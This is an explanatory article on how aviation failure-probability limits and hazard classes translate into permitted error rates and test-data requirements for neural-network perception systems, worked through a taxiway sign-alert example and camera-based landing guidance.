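# Setting failure tolerances and dataset requirements for neural networks in aircraft systems

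## How aviation sets safety levels and where neural networks depart from them

A neural network is a program whose behavior engineers set by fitting it to examples instead of writing out rules. In aircraft, its most likely uses are tasks that written rules handle badly, especially interpreting camera images to find the runway on an approach, recognize signs beside a taxiway, or spot other aircraft. Before such a system can enter service, its maker must convince an aviation authority that it is safe enough. Civil aviation sets numerical limits on how often failures may occur. The more harm a failure can do, the rarer it must be, down to about one occurrence in a billion flight hours for a failure that could destroy the aircraft. No network gets every image right, so engineers need to know its failure tolerance, which is how frequent or large its errors can be while the aircraft still meets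 its safety limits. That tolerance determines how much data they must collect to show that the network complies.

### Severity classes and their limits

For large airplanes, the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), requires that failures become less probable as their effects become worse. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes an accepted way of showing this. The analysis concerns failure conditions. A failure condition is a state of the aircraft or its occupants, caused by one or more failures, and its effects decide which of these classes it belongs to:

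| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Usual assurance level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work; possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to rely on; serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | 10⁻⁷ | B |
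| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | 10⁻⁹ | A |

The number is the quantitative safety objective for a failure condition in that class. The letter is a development assurance level, which specifies how rigorously engineers must develop the function or part, from A (strictest) to E (no safety effect). *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) reproduces this pairing of letters and classes from the industry's standard for aircraft development.

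The probability is the expected number of times the condition will occur over the lives of all airplanes of the type, divided by the total hours they will fly. An important exception for camera systems covers conditions that can arise only in one phase of flight, such as landing. The FAA applies the limit for these conditions per flight, so the maker cannot average the risk over the hours of cruise. A landing aid on a ten-hour flight therefore has to meet 10⁻⁹ per flight, whereas averaging would have allowed 10⁻⁸. However, the value for minor conditions is only a reference that makers do not have to show they meet, and for hazardous and catastrophic conditions a calculated result up to three times the limit can still pass.

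The figure of one in a billion per flight hour goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British officials put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, which gave 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. Checking the sum over every hazard proved impractical, so they assumed that an airplane has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹. A thousand airplanes that each fly 3,000 hours a year for thirty years accumulate 90 million hours, in which a condition exactly at the limit would occur 0.09 times on average. This roughly matches the verbal requirement behind the number, that the condition should not be expected to occur during the life of the fleet. The FAA warns that the values are not accident-rate goals, and that a calculated 10⁻⁹ does not suffice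 if experience indicates that the condition can happen.

Under a separate rule, no single failure may cause a catastrophic condition, however improbable that failure is. Failures that the maker cannot show to be independent count as a single failure, so if one power fault could stop two computers, the loss of both counts as one failure. The FAA makes an exception for failures that any experienced person would dismiss as unrealistic, but the maker may not use probabilities to argue for the exception. A wrong output from a network is a malfunction of the component that contains it. On the natural reading of the rule, a design in which one wrong output could by itself destroy the aircraft violates it, even if the network's measured error rate is low.

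Small aircraft get looser limits. The FAA's *System Safety Analysis and Assessment for Part 23 Airplanes* (2011), which the FAA lists as active, divides them into four classes. The letters in this table give the assurance level for the primary system, as opposed to a backup:

| Class | Typical airplane | Major | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | One piston engine, up to 6,000 pounds | 10⁻⁴ (C) | 10⁻⁵ (C) | 10⁻⁶ (C) |
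| II | Several engines or a turbine, up to 6,000 pounds | 10⁻⁵ (C) | 10⁻⁶ (C) | 10⁻⁷ (C) |
| III | Over 6,000 pounds | 10⁻⁵ (C) | 10⁻⁷ (C) | 10⁻⁸ (B) |
| IV | Commuter airplanes | 10⁻⁵ (C) | 10⁻⁷ (B) | 10⁻⁹ (A) |

The reasoning follows the Concorde pattern with different inputs. Single-engine airplanes under 6,000 pounds had about one fatal accident per 10,000 flight hours in restricted visibility, from operational and airframe-related causes. Systems accounted for about a tenth of these, and the FAA assumed ten potentially catastrophic conditions per airplane, which gives 10⁻⁴ × 0.1 ÷ 10 = 10⁻⁶. The FAA also had a policy reason for the more lenient limit. Pilots' decisions cause most accidents in small aircraft, so equipment that improves their awareness can save lives even if it is less reliable than airliner equipment, provided that owners can afford it. A catastrophic failure of a neural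 network must therefore stay below 10⁻⁹ per hour in an airliner but may reach 10⁻⁶ in a light single-engine airplane, where the assurance level drops from A to C. The single-failure rule still applies in all four classes.

### How a limit reaches a component

Engineers begin with a functional hazard assessment, in which they ask what happens if each function of the aircraft and its systems stops or goes wrong, and assign every resulting failure condition to a severity class. They can do this before settling the design because the assessment concerns functions rather than parts. Durand and colleagues give an illustrative assessment for an aircraft that uses cameras to help it land. It classes an erroneous pitch angle as catastrophic, with a limit of 10⁻⁹ per approach, and failure to detect the runway as only major, with a limit of 10⁻⁴ per approach. The network in their design does not operate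 the controls directly, and conventional systems monitor its output.

In the preliminary system safety assessment, engineers divide each safety objective for a proposed design into budgets for its parts. They usually use a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure condition back to the combinations of events that could cause it. They add the probabilities of rare events when any one of them is enough to cause the failure, and multiply them when all must happen together and are independent. In an FAA example, a catastrophic condition requires both a hidden fault, which has a 1 in 1,000 probability of being present, and a second failure, which occurs at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per flight hour. The product is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, which just meets the limit.

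The final system safety assessment repeats the examination on the implemented design and verifies that this design meets the objectives.

### Why ordinary software has no failure rate

A fault tree needs probabilities at its lowest level. Engineers have these for hardware because parts break or wear out at unpredictable moments, and service records show how often. Software does not wear out, but a program computes a wrong value when someone has made a mistake in the requirements, design or code, and it will compute the same wrong value whenever the same inputs and internal state recur. Under the FAA's definitions, errors may cause failures but "are not considered to be failures."

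Testers could once find such mistakes in simple systems by trying every case. Complex systems have too many states for that, so regulators accept development assurance instead: planned, systematic work that gives adequate confidence that engineers have found and corrected the errors. Under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, engineers must be able to trace each requirement to the lines of code that implement it, the tests that check those lines, and the test results. The assurance level sets how rigorous this work must be. Level A requires the rigor appropriate to functions whose failure would be catastrophic, but nobody claims to have measured the software's failure rate at 10⁻⁹. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) points out that the standards avoid failure probabilities on purpose. Recommended practice also leaves errors in conventional software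 out of the fault tree, so the calculation in effect treats the software as correct.

### What learning changes

Neural networks fit this arrangement poorly. A network is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, often millions of them. In supervised learning, which most work on certification considers, engineers collect inputs such as images and label each with the correct output. A loss function measures how far the network's output is from the label, and a training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the average loss small. (This loss is unrelated to "loss of function," the aviation term for a system that stops doing its job.) No engineer chooses the parameters to satisfy a requirement, and Durand and colleagues note that nobody can trace the effect of a single parameter on the output. Tracing requirements to code therefore doesn't provide the evidence it does for conventional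 software.

Developers split their labeled examples into training, validation and test data. They fit the network's parameters on the training data and use the validation data to compare versions of the network and to choose settings that training does not change, such as the number of layers. They do not use the test data during development, and Durand and colleagues want a separate quality or certification team to hold them. Keeping the test data separate matters because a network can fit the peculiarities of the examples it was developed on and do worse on new ones. The generalization gap is the difference between the network's error on the development examples and its error on all the inputs it may receive.

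A detector's wrong outputs are either false negatives, where it fails to report an object that is there, or false positives, where it reports an object that is not there. Safety engineers have to treat these errors separately because they lead to different failure conditions. In an emergency braking system that Pai analyzes, a false negative means a missing alert and a false positive means a needless one. A missing alert also differs from a loss of the system, since it can occur while all the equipment is working.

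Neural networks still produce some wrong outputs even when nobody makes a mistake in developing them. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from a French and Canadian research program of manufacturers and academics, traces these errors to three sources. The chosen type of network may be unable to represent the true relation between input and output exactly. The training data are only a sample of the possible inputs. The training algorithm may also stop at parameters that are good but not the best available. More care can reduce the error from each source, but none of the three is a bug that a reviewer could find in the code and correct.

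### The failure probability of a fixed network

Engineers normally freeze a network before it goes into service. From then on it is deterministic, so the same image always produces the same output, right or wrong. Chance enters during training, through the sample of examples and the random starting values of the parameters. Delseny and colleagues seem to contradict this when they call learning algorithms fundamentally stochastic and classical ones essentially deterministic, but the conflict mostly disappears if we separate training from use.

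The probability comes from the inputs. An aircraft meets images in varying light, weather and places, each with some frequency, and the network is wrong on a fixed subset of them. Pai defines the failure probability as the total frequency of that subset:

P(failure) = Σ 1(x) · P(x)

Here x runs over all possible inputs, P(x) is the frequency of input x in operation, and 1(x) equals 1 if the network's output for x is wrong and 0 if it is right. The result is the share of wrong outputs in an infinite sequence of inputs drawn with those frequencies. It also equals the expected loss in operation when 1(x), the simplest loss function, is used, which links the safety engineer's number to what machine-learning developers already measure.

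A network's failure probability can depend heavily on P(x). Suppose a sign detector misses 40% of signs in low sun and 1% otherwise. At an airport where 2% of images have low sun, its failure probability is 0.02 × 0.40 + 0.98 × 0.01, or about 1.8%. Where 10% of images have low sun, the same detector's failure probability is 0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.01, or 4.9%. A network's failure probability therefore holds only for a stated set of operating conditions and their frequencies, which engineers call the operational design domain.

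### Is a design error a random event?

A safety engineer may well object that a network that misses signs in low sun has a defect of the kind the definitions above class as an error, since it will miss the same sign in the same image every time. The FAA also offers its numerical limits only for "statistically controllable" contributors to a hazard. Pai accepts much of this objection. The paper's fault tree has an entry for insufficient performance of the machine-learnt component, meaning the trained model together with the software and hardware that run it and process its inputs and outputs. Pai calls the entry a departure from conventional practice and acknowledges modeling the network's misses as equivalent to random failures.

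Bugs in ordinary software also have a long-run frequency, so the formula alone does not justify treating neural networks differently. The difference is that programmers can check ordinary code against a specification and correct the bugs they find, whereas nobody can write down the exact function from pixels to "there is a runway here." Some wrong outputs will therefore remain in the finished product, and everyone involved knows it. Leaving them out of the fault tree would set their probability to zero, and even a rough estimate of their rate is better than that.

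The objection still applies wherever a calculation assumes other properties of hardware failures. Two separate hardware units often fail independently, but two copies of one network fail on the same image, so multiplying their failure probabilities gives a figure that is far too low. Consecutive video frames also look alike, so misses tend to come in runs. Averaging over conditions can be challenged too. The FAA says that the analysis should usually assign a probability of 1 to a condition the airplane is designed for, such as flight in cloud, although it accepts set probabilities for some conditions, such as strong crosswinds. If an authority applied the stricter practice to the hypothetical sign detector, it would judge the detector on its 40% miss rate in low sun, even though low sun is rare.

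### The W-shaped process

Pai expects that makers of a machine-learnt component will have to meet both a failure rate and an assurance level. They also need a different development process, because the usual route from requirements to code does not work for such components. In the conventional V-shaped process, engineers break requirements down into smaller ones until they reach code, then test from the parts up to the whole. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and the Swiss company Daedalean, describes a W-shaped process, which adds a second V for learning. After setting the requirements, engineers assemble training, validation and test data to match them, and choose the performance measures, candidate networks and computing environment. They train and compare the candidates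 on the training and validation data, then evaluate the chosen one on the test data and pass its failure cases to the safety assessment. Next they convert the model to run on the aircraft's hardware and check its speed, memory use and accuracy again, because the conversion can change its behavior. An independent check then establishes that the data fit the requirements and that the developers used them correctly throughout, since trying many models on the test data, for example, can invalidate the performance guarantee. Finally, engineers verify the system against its requirements in the conventional way.

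## From a hazard to a permitted error rate per image

A safety assessment limits how often a system may fail, while developers usually measure a detector by its errors on individual images. European guidance calls for makers to connect the two but, as Pai points out, does not specify how. *AI Safety* (2025), a conference paper about networks that choose between two answers, links their performance measures to the ways they can fail. Pai calculates a permitted error rate per image from a classified hazard, using the example of a system that warns pilots when they taxi toward a No Entry sign.

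### The warning system and its budget

A forward-facing camera films the taxiway, and a neural network checks each image for No Entry signs. Conventional software counts the detections in 12 consecutive images. If the count is high enough, the software registers a sign, and a controller alerts the cockpit. *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024) presented this system as a case study, and Pai reworks that assessment.

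The run is limited to 12 images because the system has little time to detect a sign. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots (15.4 meters per second), the pilot needs 3 seconds to react, and the brakes slow the aircraft by 6 meters per second every second. At 30 knots, the aircraft covers 46 meters before the pilot reacts and another 20 while braking, so the alert must come at least 66 meters before the sign. The network has to recognize signs from up to 85 meters away, which leaves 19 meters, or about 1.2 seconds, for detection. Twelve images in that time is about ten per second.

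Both assessments class a malfunction of the alert as minor, because the pilot is still responsible for seeing the signs and stopping, and the alert is extra protection in case the crew is distracted. The system can also brake by itself, but Pai leaves that function out of the analysis. The minor classification sets the limit at 10⁻³ per flight hour. Makers do not have to show that they meet this limit, so the example is mainly useful as a demonstration of the method.

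The fault tree divides this limit among the parts. The alert can go wrong if the cockpit warning equipment malfunctions, if other hardware fails, or if the controller malfunctions, for example because it received a wrong answer from the machine-learnt component. The equipment has no backups, so any one of these events is enough to make the alert go wrong, and the machine-learnt component can have only part of the total limit. Dmitriev and colleagues gave missed signs a budget of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. They classified a missed sign as a loss of the alert, which Pai corrects to a malfunction without changing the budget. Pai then halves the budget to get a quantitative safety objective of 2 × 10⁻⁴, since a flight encounters two No Entry signs on average.

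Pai starts with a rate per flight hour but calls the final figure both "per flight" and "per taxi operation," so the units need checking. With an average flight of four hours, 10⁻³ per flight hour corresponds to 4 × 10⁻³ per flight, and the missed-sign budget is a tenth of that limit. However, the FAA would apply the limit per flight because taxiing is a single phase of flight. That stricter limit is 10⁻³ per flight, and the missed-sign budget is 40% of it.

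Dividing 4 × 10⁻⁴ failures per flight by two signs per flight gives 2 × 10⁻⁴ failures per sign. This is also the rate per taxi operation if the aircraft passes one sign on the way out and one on the way in. It is not the rate per flight, which is still 4 × 10⁻⁴. "Per sign" is the right unit here because the rest of the calculation concerns one run of 12 images, which covers one sign.

### From one sign to one image

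Two numbers now determine whether the system meets its objective. The miss rate per image, p, is the probability that the network fails to detect a sign that is present in an image. The confirmation threshold is the number of detections, out of 12 images, that the software needs before it accepts that a sign is there. Pai chooses a threshold of 6. The detections can come in any order, so the system misses a sign when the network fails to detect it in at least 7 of the 12 images.

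Suppose that each image is missed or detected independently of the others. One particular pattern of 7 misses and 5 detections then has the probability p⁷ × (1 − p)⁵, and there are 792 such patterns. Adding the patterns with 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 misses gives the binomial formula:

P(missed sign) = Σ C(12, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ, for k = 7 to 12

Here C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 12 images are the misses. For a miss rate of 0.1 the terms are:

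| Misses among 12 images | Patterns | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 792 | 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 8 | 495 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 9 | 220 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10 to 12 | 79 | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Total | | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

The result is a quarter of the objective. The failure probability rises steeply with the miss rate and reaches the objective of 2 × 10⁻⁴ at a miss rate of 0.124. The network's failure tolerance is therefore a miss rate of about 12%, provided the misses are independent. If we had read the objective as 2 × 10⁻⁴ per flight and split it between two signs, the tolerance would be about 11%, and a network with a miss rate of 0.1 would still pass.

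Pai turns the calculation into a list of requirements, of which these are the main ones:

| Quantity | Requirement |
| --- | --- |
| Probability of missing a sign | Below 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Confirmation threshold | 6 detections in 12 images |
| Miss rate over all images the network may meet | At most 0.124 |
| Miss rate on the test data | At most 0.1 |
| "Tolerable miss ratio" within a run | At most 0.187 |

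The gap between the two limits on the miss rate allows for the network doing somewhat worse in operation than in testing, and Pai later uses half of this gap to calculate how many test images are needed. The test result is meaningful only if the test images resemble the ones the system relies on, which at full taxi speed are taken between 85 and 66 meters from the sign. A test set full of nearby signs, which are larger and easier to recognize, would make the network look better than it is.

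The last requirement in the table is hard to make sense of. Pai takes the average number of misses in a run (1.2), adds one standard deviation (1.04), and divides by 12. A run with three misses exceeds the resulting ratio, although the software tolerates six. If misses are independent, a network with a miss rate of exactly 0.1 has three or more misses in about 11% of runs. If every run had to meet the requirement, it would rule out a network that is four times safer than the safety objective requires. The ratio could work as a warning sign during testing, but it does not follow from the objective.

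Dmitriev and colleagues had reached a more lenient result for the same 12 images, with a miss rate of up to 0.19 and a threshold of 5. According to Pai, they used a Poisson distribution and acknowledged that the binomial is more precise. The Poisson distribution approximates the binomial well only when events are rare and have very many opportunities to occur, which is far from the case for 12 images with a miss rate of 0.19.

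With a threshold of 5, the system misses a sign when at least 8 images are misses. At a miss rate of 0.19, the binomial formula puts the probability of this at 4.0 × 10⁻⁴, which is twice the objective. The highest miss rate that meets the objective is 0.173. The budget was also 4 × 10⁻⁴ before it was halved for two signs, though this may be a coincidence. The choice of distribution alone does not explain the lenient rate of 0.19, because a Poisson count with the same average number of misses would put the probability of eight or more at 2.5 × 10⁻³. Dmitriev and colleagues must have set up their model in some other way.

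### Images that fail together

These figures all rest on the assumption that a miss in one image does not make a miss in the next more likely. But 12 images taken within 1.2 seconds show the same sign in the same light against the same background. Pai accepts that the images are not independent and so do not meet the binomial model's condition.

In the simplest case of dependence, the network misses either all 12 images or none. At a miss rate of 0.1 per image, the system then misses one sign in ten, which is 500 times the objective.

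The failure rate is highest when misses come in groups of exactly seven, the fewest that cause a failure. At a miss rate of 0.1, there are 1.2 misses per sign on average, so the system could fail on at most 1.2 ÷ 7, or 17%, of signs. Without any assumption about how misses cluster, a maker would need 12p ÷ 7 ≤ 2 × 10⁻⁴, which limits the miss rate p to about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. Assuming independence therefore raises the permitted miss rate by a factor of about a thousand.

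These are extreme cases, but even a little clustering can break the objective. Suppose the binomial model holds in 999 of 1,000 encounters with a sign, at a miss rate of 0.1. In the remaining encounter, glare or an unusual background makes the network miss the sign in all 12 images. The system then misses about 1.05 × 10⁻³ of signs, five times the objective. The miss rate per image rises only from 0.1 to 0.1009, and a tester would need several hundred thousand independent images to notice the difference. At a miss rate of 0.1, ordinary misses use up all but 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ of the objective, which leaves room for one completely missed sign in about 6,700 encounters.

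Weather can have a similar effect without making any sign undetectable. *Did You Miss the Sign?* (2019), a paper on road sign detectors, measured a miss rate of 25% in normal conditions, 50% in rain and 60% in fog on one dataset. Those detectors are old and their miss rates would be far too high for an aircraft, but a much better network's miss rate could also double in rain. If it rose from 9.1% to 18.2%, and it rained in one encounter in ten, the average miss rate would be 10%. Even if the misses within each encounter were independent, the system would miss 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ of signs, almost five times the binomial result for a uniform 10%. That is more than the objective allows, and about 90% of these failures would happen in the rain.

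Differences within an encounter matter much less. The sign looks about a quarter larger in the last image of the run than in the first, so the miss rate probably falls during the run. If the misses are otherwise independent, unequal rates with an average of 0.1 make seven misses slightly less likely than equal rates would. The binomial model is badly wrong when something affects the whole run.

How strongly errors in successive images depend on each other can partly be measured, and engineers have done so for a landing system discussed in the next section. Cima and colleagues describe two kinds of error. Some errors depend on accidental details, and changing a single pixel might correct them, so they should be more or less independent from one image to the next. Others occur where the network had little training data or the task is harder, and they tend to continue over many images. Because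 a good average can hide the second kind, Cima and colleagues propose measuring the error separately for different parts of the operating conditions. In the rain example, this would quickly reveal the 18.2% miss rate. It would help less with the one encounter in a thousand, unless someone had recorded its cause.

Pai answers the independence objection by saying that the binomial model serves only to set requirements. The maker must verify the finished component on real, correlated image sequences and may not use the binomial calculation as evidence that the component is safe. Pai also argues that a network that misses at random lies between an ideal network and one that always fails, so the requirements meet the objective "by construction" and describe the worst tolerable behavior.

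The first part of this reply is right, but the second part does not hold for the requirement on single images. The networks in the examples above all have miss rates of 0.1 or slightly more, well under the 0.124 that supposedly just meets the objective, yet each misses more signs than the objective allows. Independent misses are also far from the worst case for a given miss rate. Together, the requirements do guarantee safety, but only because the first is the objective itself. A component that verifiably misses fewer than 2 × 10⁻⁴ of signs is good enough whatever its miss rate per image.

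The per-image error rate of 0.1 is still a useful training target, since developers can measure it quickly and a network far from it will probably fail later. It adds little as safety evidence, which has to come from complete encounters, where 12 images of one sign count as a single trial. To verify a failure rate of 2 in 10,000 directly, the maker needs many thousands of separate encounters under representative conditions, which take much more work to collect than the same number of images.

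*Safety Process for AI-based Application* (Dalla Corte, 2026), a master's thesis written with the helicopter maker Leonardo, also uses the binomial step, to convert an error rate per output into a failure rate per flight hour. Dalla Corte calls independence a strong assumption and therefore leaves the conversion out of the recommended method, as a possible future development. The thesis also lists dependence between consecutive errors as an uncertainty in its example system and proposes a correlation analysis to address it. I expect most makers to end up doing something similar, because video frames are unavoidably correlated.

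### Missed signs against false alarms

A lower confirmation threshold would make missed signs rarer, but it would also let more false alarms through. Pai sets false alarms aside by assuming that nothing in view could be mistaken for a No Entry sign, and admits that the requirements are more optimistic than they should be as a result. The same binomial formula can fill the gap. Suppose that the network reports a sign in 5% of images that contain none, again independently. This table shows what different thresholds do:

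| Confirmation threshold | Highest miss rate that meets the objective | Missed signs at a miss rate of 0.1 | False confirmations per run of 12 images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.173 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 6 | 0.124 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 7 | 0.083 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.9 × 10⁻⁷ |

(Pai reads slightly higher limits off a chart, 0.177 for a threshold of 5 and 0.087 for 7. At those values the formula gives about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ and 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, a little over the objective.)

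Each step up in the threshold makes missed signs at least ten times more frequent and false confirmations at least fifteen times rarer. With a miss rate of 0.1, a threshold of 7 no longer meets the objective.

The two columns of errors are not directly comparable, because the system has only one chance to miss each sign but can raise a false alarm at any moment. Dalla Corte's conversion accounts for this by multiplying the probability for one run by the number of outputs. At ten images per second, a ten-minute taxi has 6,000 outputs. If the software checks the latest 12 images each time a new one arrives, a threshold of 6 gives 6,000 × 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, or about 0.07 false alarms per taxi. This estimate is too high, because neighboring runs share 11 images and the calculation counts the same false alarm several times. Counting only the moments when the number of detections rises from five to six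 gives about 0.03, or one false alarm in roughly 33 taxi operations.

That is 150 times the objective of 2 × 10⁻⁴. The comparison is fair because the event in Pai's fault tree includes false alarms as well as missed signs. The calculation, however, allots the whole objective to missed signs. At a miss rate of 0.1, missed signs account for 5 × 10⁻⁵ per taxi operation, which leaves 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ for false alarms. To stay within that, the network could report a nonexistent sign in only about 2% of images, a requirement that a maker who ignored false alarms would have no reason to write.

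The independence of errors between images is just as doubtful here. Cima and colleagues mention that a network for detecting aircraft consistently mistook traffic cones for helicopters. A network will misclassify such an object in image after image, so any threshold low enough to confirm real signs will also confirm the false detection.

Developers can also adjust the network's score threshold, the minimum confidence required to report a detection. Lowering it reduces misses in each image but produces more false detections, and it does not solve the weather problem. In *Did You Miss the Sign?*, bringing the miss rate in rain and fog down to the normal 25% would have required accepting every candidate the detector proposed. The right threshold also changed with the conditions and the dataset, so one tuned for dry weather cannot be relied on in rain.

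### The same kind of error in stricter classes

The minor classification depends on what the aircraft does with the network's output. In *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications*, Schumann describes three versions of a runway sign classifier. The version that only announces signs to a pilot who is fully in charge gets assurance level D. A version that also triggers emergency stops gets level C, and one for autonomous aircraft gets level A or B.

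The binomial formula makes the stricter classes look easy to reach. For large airplanes, each step from minor to major to hazardous divides the limit by 100. If the sign detector kept the same share of the limit, its objective would be 2 × 10⁻⁶ per sign for a major condition and 2 × 10⁻⁸ for a hazardous one. With a threshold of 6, a miss rate of about 6% would be enough for major and about 3% for hazardous. Moving from minor to hazardous would thus make the objective 10,000 times stricter but require a miss rate only four times lower, because a failure needs seven misses and each becomes less likely.

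This result gives engineers reason to doubt the formula. No such allowance applies to signs that the network misses in every image. These may make up at most one in 5,000 signs under the minor objective and one in 50 million under the hazardous one. The system's safety depends more on these rare, persistent misses as the class gets stricter, yet they barely affect the miss rate per image.

Cima and colleagues provide a second hazard assessment, for a camera system that detects other aircraft. A network marks possible aircraft in each image, and conventional software combines the marks into tracks. A new track starts out as tentative, and the system reports it only after confirming it with further detections, much like the count in the taxiing example. They consider one version that advises a pilot and one that feeds a fully autonomous aircraft:

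| Failure | Advising a pilot | Fully autonomous |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Function lost, failure reported, no threat | Minor | Minor |
| Function lost, failure reported, threat present | Minor | Hazardous |
| Function lost, failure not reported, no threat | Major | Hazardous |
| Function lost, failure not reported, threat present | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
| Wrong output, detected | Minor | Hazardous |
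| Wrong output, not detected, no threat | Major | Catastrophic |
| Wrong output, not detected, threat present | Hazardous | Catastrophic |

(For the advisory version, a reported loss is a single condition whether or not there is a threat. For the autonomous version, undetected wrong output is likewise a single condition.)

A threat here means another aircraft that could collide with this one. A pilot who knows that the system has failed can look out for traffic, so the effect is minor. Without a warning, the pilot may notice the failure too late. Cima and colleagues do not count on air traffic control to reduce the risk, since it may not be available in the airspace where the system operates. They assume that pilots stay as alert as they would without the system. If pilots rely on it and look outside less, the classifications for the advisory version are too lenient. The minor classification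 of the sign alert depends on the same assumption.

When the network misses an aircraft, the system does not detect the error, so it cannot report a failure. A miss matters most when there is a threat, so it should be classed as an unreported failure in the presence of a threat, which is hazardous for the advisory version and catastrophic for the autonomous one. Equipment checks that catch a dead camera or a crashed computer do not justify a milder class for a miss. A missed No Entry sign is also an unreported failure at the critical moment, so its classification as minor has to be justified by the pilot's own lookout and the milder consequences of an error at taxiing speed.

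These limits are easier to meet because threats are rare. If unreported losses of the advisory function occur at 10⁻⁵ per flight hour and at most one in 100 coincides with a threat, the system meets both the major limit and the hazardous limit of 10⁻⁷ for the larger airplanes in the study. To find how often the network misses a threat, engineers would multiply the frequency of threats by the probability of missing one. For example, if an aircraft came onto a collision course once in 10,000 flight hours, the advisory system could miss one in 1,000 of these threats and still meet 10⁻⁷. The autonomous version, with a limit of 10⁻⁹, could miss one in 100,000. The authority would first have to accept the figure for how often threats occur.

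Getting from there to a miss rate per image would take the same steps as for the signs, but Daedalean kept the fault trees and the analysis of the tracking software confidential, so no figure comparable to the 0.1 is public. Persistent misses would seriously complicate any such calculation. In one of the study's examples, a distant helicopter takes up a single pixel of a 12-megapixel image, and it will be hardly any easier to see in the next few images.

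False detections also become more serious as the system gains authority. In the advisory version, false alerts about traffic on the ground during takeoff or landing count as major because they distract the crew at a critical time, so the system is supposed to suppress its output below 300 feet. In the autonomous version, a false detection could make the aircraft pitch down close to the ground, which is catastrophic. Missing an aircraft is also catastrophic, so engineers can no longer choose a confirmation threshold that favors the less dangerous error. They have to make both errors extremely rare, which requires a better network or independent information from other sensors.

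## Tolerances for position estimates in camera-based landing guidance

Unlike a sign detector, which is either right or wrong about an image, a system that estimates an aircraft's position always has some error. Engineers therefore cannot count its failures until they decide how large an error is dangerous and how long it may last. They then have to work out what errors the network can make in an image without exceeding this limit.

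The most detailed public example is a joint project of the FAA and Daedalean, the company that built the traffic detector in the previous section. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) covers a camera-based landing system from hazard analysis to test flights in Florida. This was a research project, and the team simplified or left out several steps that certification would require.

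### When an error counts as a failure

Satellite navigation has the same problem, and aviation has established terms for it, which Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, apply to cameras. The alert limit is the largest error at which the operation is still safe. The integrity risk is the probability of exceeding that limit without a warning:

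P(|estimate − true value| > alert limit, and no warning)

An error is less serious if the system warns of it, because the pilot or autopilot can switch to another source. The system cannot measure its true error in flight, so it calculates a protection level, an upper bound on the error that holds with the required probability. If the protection level is above the alert limit, the system reports that it is unavailable. A bound that is larger than necessary is therefore safe but makes the system unavailable more often.

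Balduzzi and colleagues include nearly the same quantity in their requirements, the probability that the output is still marked valid when the guidance error exceeds a certain value. They also limit how long the system may take to detect a runway in view. They do not publish the target values, so the limits in the calculations below are illustrative.

### The landing system and its hazards

The camera takes six 12-megapixel images per second. One network finds runways in them, and conventional software tracks each runway from image to image. Once the pilot selects a runway or the flight plan specifies one, the software crops the image around it. A second network uses the crop to estimate six quantities that describe the runway's outline, such as the angle between its two sides and the vanishing point where they would meet. A formula converts these into the aircraft's position and orientation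 relative to the runway. It needs the runway's width from a database, because a wide runway far away can look the same as a narrow one nearby. A filter then smooths the estimates. The system works in daylight and clear weather, from 2 nautical miles (3.7 km) to 0.3 nautical miles (560 m) before the runway.

The hazard assessment covers one version that advises a pilot and one that guides an autonomous aircraft:

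| Failure | Advising a pilot | Fully autonomous |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runway detection lost, with or without warning | Minor | Minor |
| Something else detected as a runway | Minor | Not listed |
| Runway in view not detected | Minor | Not listed |
| Guidance lost, with warning | Minor | Minor |
| Guidance lost, without warning | Minor | Hazardous |
| Wrong guidance, with warning | Minor | Minor |
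| Wrong guidance, without warning | Major | Catastrophic |
| Monitoring lost | Major | Catastrophic |
| Monitoring gives false alarms | Minor | Minor |

The classifications for the advisory version depend on the pilot being able to see the runway and noticing when the guidance is wrong. In an autonomous aircraft, nobody would notice the error, and the aircraft could fly into the ground. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore call for an independent system that checks the guidance against other sensors.

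The paper assigns assurance level D to runway detection in both versions. Guidance and monitoring get level C in the advisory version and level A in the autonomous one. Level D for detection is hard to reconcile with the paper's own fault tree for wrong guidance without warning, which includes locking on to the wrong runway or to something that is not a runway. Both are detection errors, and in an autonomous aircraft they could contribute to a catastrophic condition.

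The same tree includes a wrong runway width in the database, a wrong selection by the crew, and a position that the system extrapolated instead of measured. It has no separate entry for an inaccurate estimate by the second network, although most of the safety assessment concerns that error. The nearest entry is "incorrect derived quantities." Another tree traces an unannounced loss of guidance to causes such as a failed light sensor or several missed detections in a row. Neither tree contains probabilities.

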